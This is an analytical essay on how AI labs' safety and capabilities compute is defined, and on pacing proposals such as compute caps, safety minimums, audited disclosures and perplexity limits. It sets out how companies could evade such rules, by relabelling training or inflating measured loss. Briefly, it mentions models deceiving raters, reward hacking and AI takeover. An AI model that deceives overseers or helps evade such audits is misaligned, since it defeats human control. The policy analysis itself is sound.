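Anthropic also reports on its public mission in the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and it intends to publish a report like it every year. The report is organized around five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Progress toward a goal doesn't measure spending on it, though goals seem a reasonable way for a company to explain itself.

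### Counting people and papers from outside

People who can't see a company's accounts can still count its staff and publications, and staff counts can give an early warning. In August 2024, following the resignations of Sutskever and Leike in May, Fortune listed safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI. The eight people it named included John Schulman, a cofounder.

Schulman's case shows how rough a count by job title is. He helped write both the PPO paper and the InstructGPT paper. Counting him as a safety researcher means counting all his hours as safety work, including those he spent making ChatGPT a better product. For researchers who work on post-training, such product work may be most of the job.

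Headcounts are also becoming a less informative measure of how much research a safety team does, because a few people can direct many AI agents. By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The best-known count of publications is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They selected those relevant to "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". They include technical approaches for making AI systems behave as intended without causing unintended harm, even as the systems become more capable and autonomous.

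It is hard to tell from this definition alone whether a paper on RLHF belongs in the count. InstructGPT aimed to make a model behave as its users intended, so it fits the second part of the definition well. But getting a model to write a requested story about a frog has very little to do with large-scale risks. A strict reader might include only RLHF papers on dangerous failures, such as models that deceive the people rating them, while a generous reader could include nearly all RLHF papers. Since RLHF had become a standard part of language models by the end of the period, their totals could be quite different.

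The total number of included papers has changed between versions of this study. IAPS's page lists 61, while another version of the summary lists 80 for the same three companies and dates. A difference of almost a third within one project, under one definition, suggests caution about small differences between companies.

Counting papers also has more basic problems. Each paper counts once, whether it took a weekend or two years. Companies choose what to publish, so a laboratory that releases all of its safety research but keeps its best training methods secret will look much more devoted to safety in its publications than in its budget.

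A laboratory can also look less devoted to safety than it is. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, another outside count, found a strong downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's publications. The author was surprised, and suggested that the share of actual safety research might not have changed, because the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have started to publish more. If a company publishes 20 safety pieces among 40 in one year and 20 among 100 in the next, its safety share falls from 50% to 20% although the number of safety pieces stays the same. The author still thought that Anthropic's reputation for safety rested mostly on what it had published around 2023.

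### One budget of 100 units

To illustrate how much a laboratory's safety spending depends on the definition of safety work, suppose it uses 100 units of compute for research in a year, divided as follows.

| Use | Units | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research, such as looking for hidden bad behavior | 6 | 6 |
| Behavior training, such as RLHF for helpful and harmless answers | 10 | 16 |
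| Monitoring of AI agents and risky training runs | 4 | 20 |
| Other research | 80 | 100 |

The laboratory can accurately report a safety share of 6%, 16% or 20%, depending on what it counts. Roughly following the rule Anthropic used gives 6%. Someone who thinks, as Ouyang and colleagues did, that getting a model to do what its users intend is alignment research would report 16%. Including everything in the budget meant to reduce harm gives 20%. Someone who regards RLHF as product development but counts monitoring as safety work would leave out only the behavior training and get 10%.

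A laboratory could also divide the 10 units of behavior training. DeepSeek-R1's training used 26,000 mathematics questions and 12,000 questions about harmlessness, so about 32% of these questions concerned safety. If the laboratory counted the same share of its behavior training as safety work, it would add 3.2 units to the 6 and report 9.2%. Using the amount of text the model wrote, rather than the number of questions, would probably lower the result, because mathematical reasoning tends to run long. The laboratory would learn little from either method about which questions changed the model's behavior.

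All of these figures depend on what the laboratory includes in the denominator. If it uses another 100 units to serve customers and includes them, the figures fall from 6%, 16% and 20% to 3%, 8% and 10%.

Whether a company appears to be improving can also depend on the definition. Suppose that next year the laboratory moves 5 units from other research to behavior training because customers have complained that its chatbot is curt. The narrow share stays at 6%, but the broadest one rises from 20% to 25%. If instead the laboratory runs riskier experiments and has to move 3 units from dedicated safety research to monitoring, the broadest share stays at 20% while the narrow one falls from 6% to 3%.

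## Compute limits that depend on the definition of capabilities work

So far, the definition of safety work has affected a company's reputation more than what it can train. That would change if a law capped compute for capabilities research or required a minimum amount for safety research, because the label on a training run could then determine whether the company may start it.

Proposals of this kind multiplied after July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the employees reason that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down would help. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will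 arrive by 2028. IFP finds some evidence of rapid progress toward it, but considers the risks less well understood and "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, separates three kinds of policy. Input limits reduce the resources for improving AI, safety gates hold up development until a company meets a standard, and speed limits cap progress in a given period. Leicht thinks that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also "fairly easy to game". To enforce a cap on capabilities research, auditors would have to decide which computing jobs count as capabilities research. Some alternatives don't require sorting jobs, such as limits on tested capabilities or on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) discusses pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities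 for pacing the frontier*.

### Minimum shares for safety

In 2024, before the letter, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in his paper on dividing compute. Because the target was a share of budgets rather than compute, a company could have moved toward it by hiring people. "Ethical use" also includes work that a narrow definition of safety would leave out.

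In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*. One of the options it proposes would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

A LessWrong user, ptd (2026), made a more modest proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the Binance theft in October 2026, scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where ptd says safety often makes up 20% to 30% of capital costs.

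The trigger of 205 seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, but calls this heavily simplified. On that assumption, the 36 points from 169 to 205 would multiply the danger by about 150. ptd puts the damage from the Binance theft at $3 billion to $6 billion. Multiplying that by 150 gives $450 billion to $900 billion, a range that includes ptd's figure of $700 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. ptd describes 25% as obviously not enough, since one forecast places AI that outperforms top human experts at 210 points, only five points after the trigger. ptd still argues for 25% because companies might accept it, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

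The nuclear comparison holds only if safety spending is as easy to identify in an AI company as in a power plant. A containment building has little use apart from safety, but RLHF on a chatbot also improves the product.

A compute minimum for safety also doesn't necessarily slow capabilities research, because a company can meet it with compute it was using to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, calls such a minimum a "safety floor" and says that to enforce it, a regulator would have to check, among other things, how the company classifies its compute. It says the same about the AI Futures Project's pair of minimums. Even a pause on capabilities research would need a check of this kind if the company could move the freed compute to safety research.

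### Dean and Larsen's audited accounts

Before anyone can enforce such shares, auditors need reliable records of how companies use their chips. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing requires verified compute allocation disclosures, including plans that restrict something other than compute. For example, if a rule barred companies from using their newest models for research, a company could obey it on the chips its auditors watch and break it on others. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the company used its disclosed compute as reported and has no hidden compute.

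*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed design. Each company would keep a database of everything that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job would record the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets. It would also link to any AI agent that launched the job and to any agents or further jobs that the job started. For a customer's request, the entry would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether that text later feeds into training. It would include a transcript unless the customer has an agreement that the company keeps no data.

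The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would separately estimate how much compute was idle, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in service.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example company before and after pacing.

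| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities totals of 66% before and 20% after include customer traffic that feeds into training. If this traffic were not counted as capabilities work, a company could get training data from its customers' requests while reporting the compute as service to customers.

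Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish its allocation, along with its method, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also randomly choose perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects to describe, weighting the choice by the compute each project used. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to go through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies must publish under California's SB 53, and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully themselves if they might be liable for a false report.

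An outside auditor would verify this. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities might actually be using 21%.

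In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

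Companies could start publishing before any cap exists. Larsen and Dean argue that a company that chose to slow down could then prove it to competitors and the public, and that a later law could build on a process that had already had some testing.

### Any positive effect on capabilities

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", explicitly including compute for work that also helps safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes.

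Under this rule, the cap would cover most of the reinforcement learning that companies use to improve models' behavior. OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 would count because it also rewarded helpfulness. The whole last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training would count too, including the questions about harmlessness, because it also trained the model in mathematics. Even Rosu and Wang's project to train a model to investigate other models' hidden behavior might count, because it made that model much better at a difficult task.

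Other safety work would stay outside the limit. Someone can test a finished model for deception without improving it, and the classifiers that screen customers' requests are accounted for separately. Anthropic similarly left mixed work out of its 6% figure for safety research.

The word "any" is stricter than the rest of the proposal. Dean and Larsen define non-capabilities research as work with "minimal" capabilities externalities, and safety-related internal use of models as use without "significant" ones. If a new way of training a model to admit uncertainty also raises its programming score by half a point, that positive effect makes the training capabilities work under the main rule, but a reviewer could reasonably call half a point minimal. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they don't have a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little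 as long as companies can't get large capability gains from compute classed as non-capabilities work.

Reviewers also can't tell how a job affected capabilities from the code and data in the database. Measuring that requires a comparison with a model that didn't receive the training. The same safety training can lower one model's capabilities and raise another's, as Chen and colleagues found, and a classifier looking at their two jobs beforehand would have had little reason to treat them differently. Reviewers would therefore have to sort jobs by type and likely effects.

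### Westover and Sheffield's definition

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives a definition designed for this kind of sorting. It was published on the same day as Dean and Larsen's proposal, and Larsen commented on drafts of it.

They want the definition to meet three requirements. Restricting compute for "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. And the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

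Defining capabilities work by the kind of activity is more manageable than the dispute over RLHF suggests, because people need to agree only on what a training run did, not on how much it accelerated AI. Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on how much RLHF had accelerated AI, but they would easily have agreed that a particular run trained a general-purpose assistant.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity, meets all three requirements. They prefer a narrower one because companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because access to the models outside the companies spreads power and knowledge of what AI can do more widely. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both exemptions if they proved too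 hard to judge.

They think the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure whether an activity will really improve capabilities, so they don't claim to do so. They would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that speeds up AI. They also care little about how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

With that preference, RLHF that makes an assistant both more helpful and less harmful would probably count as a capabilities activity, since its purpose is broad and its effects on capabilities are at least doubtful. Training a model only to refuse requests for chemical weapons would much more plausibly count as a narrow safety activity. Cases between these two are harder to classify. Training for honesty, for example, may look narrow, but its effects can spread to other behavior, as Jagadeesh and colleagues found. An auditor would have to decide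 whether any of those effects were gains in capability.

### Less safety training or more relabelling

A broad definition could discourage safety work that also makes models better. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 10 for behavior training such as RLHF, and faces a cap of 15 on capabilities work. If behavior training counts toward the cap, the company has 5 units left for other capabilities work. Using compute to make the model more honest then leaves less for making it more capable, so the company has a reason to cut any behavior training its customers wouldn't miss.

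Under a broad definition, a safety method that also improved capabilities would use up part of the cap, while one that improved only safety would not. This would be an odd result for people who, like AE Studio, want safety methods with a negative alignment tax. Researchers would have a reason to look for methods with no effect on capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022, but companies might be less interested in deploying them.

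The damage may be smaller than this example suggests. Much safety research runs on small models and would use little of the cap even if it counted. Companies also can't sell a chatbot that insults people, so they would keep much of their behavior training under any cap. The work most at risk is safety training that needs a frontier model and a lot of compute but that customers barely notice, such as long training runs to reduce rare but serious failures. Dean and Larsen's example does leave room for compute-heavy safety research that doesn't affect capabilities, since other research grows from 4% to 11%.

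A narrow definition has the opposite problem. If behavior training is exempt, the company in the example can spend 15 units on capabilities research and 10 on RLHF, and if the RLHF improves the model as much per unit, the real total is 25. If the company used "alignment" as broadly as Ouyang and colleagues did, it could sincerely call most of its post-training alignment. It could also add harmlessness questions to a mathematics training run, as DeepSeek did for other reasons, and describe the whole run as safety training.

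Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities work among the ways around a cap that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception. The published sample of projects is a partial defense. If 10% of a company's non-capabilities compute were mislabelled, each report's sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. But readers would still have to recognize the problem from a short description, which could be as innocuous as "training the assistant to follow instructions more reliably".

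Companies could also move capabilities work outside. Another firm could rent a company's model as a customer, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back. The compute would be recorded as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. This is stricter than Dean and Larsen's approach, which allows training on customer traffic but counts it toward capabilities.

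For a cap, the broad definition seems better, even though it also limits safety training. A company that wants to get around the cap will look for whatever the definition exempts, and exempting post-training would create a large and growing loophole. Raising the cap to 25 units to make room for behavior training wouldn't ensure that this training happens, because the company could use all 25 units for other things. A regulator worried about this could require some behavior training instead of exempting it.

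A company has an incentive to classify RLHF as safety work under either a cap on capabilities compute or a minimum for safety compute, because doing so keeps RLHF out of the capped total or counts it toward the minimum. Under either rule, the cautious choice is to treat mixed work as capabilities work.

### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know much more than regulators about their own work and it expects most research to be a mixture of both. For its 25% minimum for safety compute, it therefore proposes that companies either publish the code and results of everything they do with that compute or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would mainly check that companies had published the work, not whether it was really about safety.

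The idea relies on competition to discourage companies from using this compute for capabilities research, since a company that did so would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its rivals. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise toward 25% if the arrangement advanced safety without advancing capabilities much. Companies could withhold some code with prior approval, for instance if it revealed a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and would have to make sure any capabilities progress became public.

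The AI Futures Project recognizes that too much openness could make the research less useful. A company won't want to run safety experiments on its best production code if it has to publish that code, so its researchers might study systems unlike the ones that matter. Companies also sometimes publish capabilities research willingly, as OpenAI did with PPO and DeepSeek did with GRPO, even though rivals can then use the methods. Under a rule meant to slow the whole industry, published capabilities research could do more harm than research that stays inside one company.

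The group also describes what it calls a competitive alternative, in which auditors would verify that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by applying the results to its frontier models. A regulator could then adjust the minimum to account for this gain. Auditors would no longer have to give each project a single label, but they would have to estimate capabilities externalities, which is hard for the same reasons as before.

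Restricting which models companies use for research, instead of how much compute, doesn't fully avoid the problem either. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would then have to decide whether a model was helping with AI research, which is probably easier than separating safety from capabilities. But if the rule exempted safety research, they would have to make that distinction too. In the post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean tentatively judge compute caps to be about as good as such delays or slightly better. They favor combining the two if politics allows, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has more effect later.

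IFP would restrict less. It proposes identifying the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and acting only once they pass a threshold. This would encourage companies to move resources toward serving customers, new applications or safety research. Most capabilities work could continue, and IFP says that progress might still be much faster than today. A regulator would still need a definition of safety research to tell whether companies had moved resources as intended.

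### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where the compute should come from if safety research gets more of it. His model covers the period in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Without any new rule, this takes 18 months, and the laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of humans permanently losing control of AI, while limiting customers' loss of service and delaying no capability milestone by more than 12 months.

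The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share reduces the speed to about 71%. Better AI and growing compute also speed it up over time. If x is the share of compute for capability research, the period ends in the month t for which

2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √(x / 50%)

The table applies this formula to several shares.

| Share for capability research | End of the period | Delay |
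|---|---|---|
| 50% | month 18 | none |
| 25% | month 22.1 | 4.1 months |
| 15% | month 25.4 | 7.4 months |
| 10% | month 28.2 | 10.2 months |
| 5% | month 33.1 | 15.1 months |

The delays are fairly short because a laboratory that slows down has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. The 7.4-month delay for a 15% share is less than the year that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% cap, but their example company starts from a higher capabilities share. The estimates aren't independent, since Gan takes several of his inputs from the AI Futures Project.

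Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is the share of compute for safety research, the laboratory learns at

½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

times the original speed. Half of the learning thus needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying the models it has deployed. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

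In Gan's main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. If the shares of compute stay constant throughout the period and all the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share is about 35% instead of 45%, and the safety share is almost 15% instead of 5%. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of the value, because they give up the least valuable uses first.

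Spending more of the safety compute early is better still, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. With this timing, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51% if it would be 75% without any new rule, and to 14% if it would be 25%. The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says his results follow from such judgments and aren't estimates of the real risk.

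Taking the compute from capability research reduces danger more per unit, by 25% in the main case, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability arrives. The slower pace also means more time at each level of danger, but the extra knowledge outweighs this in the main case. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need at the end of the period. Gan finds it better to take the safety compute from customers alone if they could use all of that freed compute, and to take some from capability research too if they could use none of it. His break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

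The answer also depends on how much compute customers get now. Gan cites one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, taking compute from capability research is the cheaper option in the model, even if customers could use all the compute this frees.

Gan assumes that the regulator can see every use of compute and enforce the shares, and that the laboratory has no aims of its own and so never relabels its work. If a company under a 15% cap on capability research passed off another 10 percentage points of it as alignment, its real share would be 25%, and the delay given by the formula would fall from 7.4 months to 4.1.

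Honest safety research can have a similar effect if it also advances capability. This spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less, but it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Gan finds that a regulator can commit to constant shares early, with little loss, without knowing how productive safety research will be. This no longer holds if the regulator doesn't know how large the spillover is, because the spillover changes how much customers lose under a given set of shares and therefore which shares keep that loss acceptable.

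The AI Futures Project assumes in its own projections that safety research using 25% of a company's compute advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capabilities research would. If the official capabilities share is also 5%, this spillover doubles the effective share to 10%. In Gan's formula, that shortens the delay by about a third, from 15.1 months to 10.2, even though the company has classified every job correctly.

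## Which classification a regulator could use

Better classification can't remove this spillover, but a regulator who relies on labels still has to choose a basis for them: the algorithm, the source of the reward, the purpose of the work, or its effect on the model. A good basis would be one that an outsider can check, that a company can't evade by relabelling its work, and that corresponds to the level of risk.

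### The same four jobs under each test

Suppose a laboratory runs four jobs. It trains a model on mathematics questions with GRPO, as DeepSeek did. It trains an assistant with PPO on people's general preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It trains a model not to deceive users and checks whether the model's capabilities have changed. It also does research on reward models, and this research makes the resulting assistants better behaved and more skilled.

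The first table gives the label each test would assign. The verdicts in both tables are inferences from the evidence on each test, not ratings published in the studies.

| Job | Algorithm | Source of the reward | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on mathematics | No label | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| PPO on general human preferences | No label | Safety | Safety for some teams, product development for others | Mixed, and largely a more useful model |
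| Training against deception, with capability checks | No label | Depends on how the developers detect deception | Safety | Safety, if the checks find no gain in capability |
| Reward-model research that improves behavior and skill | No label | Depends on the data behind the reward model | Whatever the researchers say it is | Both |

If a regulator classified GRPO as a capabilities algorithm, the cap would cover Chen and colleagues' safety training. A company could also avoid the cap by training on mathematics with PPO, which Guo and colleagues found nearly as good as GRPO once they had tuned it.

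Classifying training by the source of its reward gives clear answers for mathematics and for general preferences, but a company can change the source without changing much of what the model learns. For example, if it paid mathematicians to pick the better of two solutions, its mathematics training would count as safety work.

Classifying by purpose gives the deception job the label most people would want. An auditor can look for evidence of purpose in project proposals and internal messages, but a company that gains from a particular label will soon learn to write its proposals to get it.

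Under the effect test, a company gains nothing by renaming a job. But nobody can measure the effect until the company has used the compute. The measurement must also be sensitive enough to detect the capability gains that a regulator enforcing a cap would be looking for. A test as loose as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's could miss a gain of about ten points.

Reward-model research is especially hard to judge by effect, because a reward model has no effect until someone uses it to train another model. That effect can be large. In 2025 OpenAI's system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier".

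| Basis for the label | Can an outsider check it? | Can a company get round it by relabelling? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes, from the training code | Yes, by switching algorithms | No |
| Source of the reward | Mostly, with access to code and data | Yes, by producing a similar reward another way | Weakly |
| Purpose | Only through documents and interviews | Very easily | Weakly |
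| Effect | Yes, but only after training | Not by renaming, though it may choose favorable tests | Best of the four, but incompletely |

Even a training method's effect on capabilities is an incomplete guide to risk. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, the most worrying change was in the model's behavior rather than its programming ability.

If a rule must use labels, the most workable approach is probably to sort jobs in advance by type of activity, as Westover and Sheffield propose, and then measure the effects of a random sample. A company that called a productive training run "safety" would risk being caught, and the regulator wouldn't need a before-and-after comparison for every job.

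### Training compute under the EU's AI Act

Some rules don't use the safety or capabilities label. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In principle, a regulator can apply this threshold without deciding whether any of the training was safety work.

Most estimates of training compute include only the final pre-training run. According to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the EU's total is broader and covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Besides pre-training, this includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Post-training can therefore count toward the EU's threshold.

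But the word "intended" makes purpose relevant again. A company could argue that it meant its harmlessness training to make the model safer, not more capable, and leave that compute out. Suppose pre-training used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and post-training used 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the company excludes half of the post-training compute as safety work, the total falls to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

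This matters only for models close to the threshold, and less is at stake than under a cap, because crossing the threshold brings more scrutiny instead of ending the training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely.

The quoted wording does not cover changes made after deployment, so those need a separate rule. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a new model, and one fine-tuned with fewer as a "derivative" of the original. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, though the Commission may have revised this since.

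A line of either kind depends on the amount of extra training, not its purpose, so it is fairly hard to game by relabelling. But it can still miss a major change. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about one fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model. If another company had done that training on DeepSeek's model, the added compute would have stayed below a one-third line despite the model's large gain on the AIME.

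### Why post-training weakens compute as a measure

This point is part of a broader argument that Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind made in 2025. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Post-training has weakened that relationship because a computing operation used to train a model to reason can add much more capability than one used for further pre-training.

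The main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that had extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed these scores very little. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because o1 also used more compute to produce each answer.

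Simply adding up operations would therefore put the two models at almost the same level. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight in the total, but it would need to know how much capability each kind of training adds. Epoch AI thinks researchers understand this poorly, especially because the methods interact. For instance, reasoning training works better with a strong base model and a good reward model.

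Some compute doesn't enter the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and regulators usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Rules also tend to leave out the compute for building and running reward models, even though this can involve generating millions of answers. The laboratory's reward-model research could therefore stay under a compute threshold even if nobody called it safety work.

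Tools add capability without further training. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by giving them access to files and other software.

Epoch AI's later *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup came in 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing fits the argument about post-training but doesn't establish the cause.

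A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, an auditor can check the amount afterward, and the unit is the same for every company. Epoch AI doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute. It suggests combining compute with capability tests, or regulating particular applications or whole organizations so that less depends on what counts as training.

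### OpenAI's proposal for limits on pre-training loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what pre-training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. If that is right, a regulator could follow the most important part of AI progress with a single number, the pre-training loss:

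loss = − average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

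Under a limit on loss alone, nobody would have to classify any of the four jobs, because all of them could go ahead. A company could do as much harmlessness training as it wanted without using up an allowance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute because companies are learning to get more out of the same compute. That improvement shows up in the loss, but a compute threshold misses it.

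Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80, so the second appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this example, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that such adjustments were easy. The models would also have to predict the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

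A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

A milder version would be enough to get under a limit. Suppose a company trains its model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token that never appears in real text. Every other probability falls by 10%, which adds 0.11 to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.69 would be measured at 0.80. When using the model, the company could block the token and get the original probabilities back.

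An auditor who read the training code would notice this, but some cases are less clear. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company stops training its models to predict one token at a time, perhaps for good technical reasons, and the loss gets worse as a result. The auditor would then have to judge why the company made the change, which is again a question about intent. Davidmanheim still thinks the loss is harder to game than most plausible measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, thinks the loss is very easy to game.

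### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and explained why he thought a limit on loss would not be enough. His most important objection is that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), show how far loss and capability can diverge. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

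OpenAI's published loss curve supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so a limit adopted now would restrict more than it would have then. OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and a change in how it splits text into tokens may have distorted the older part of the curve.

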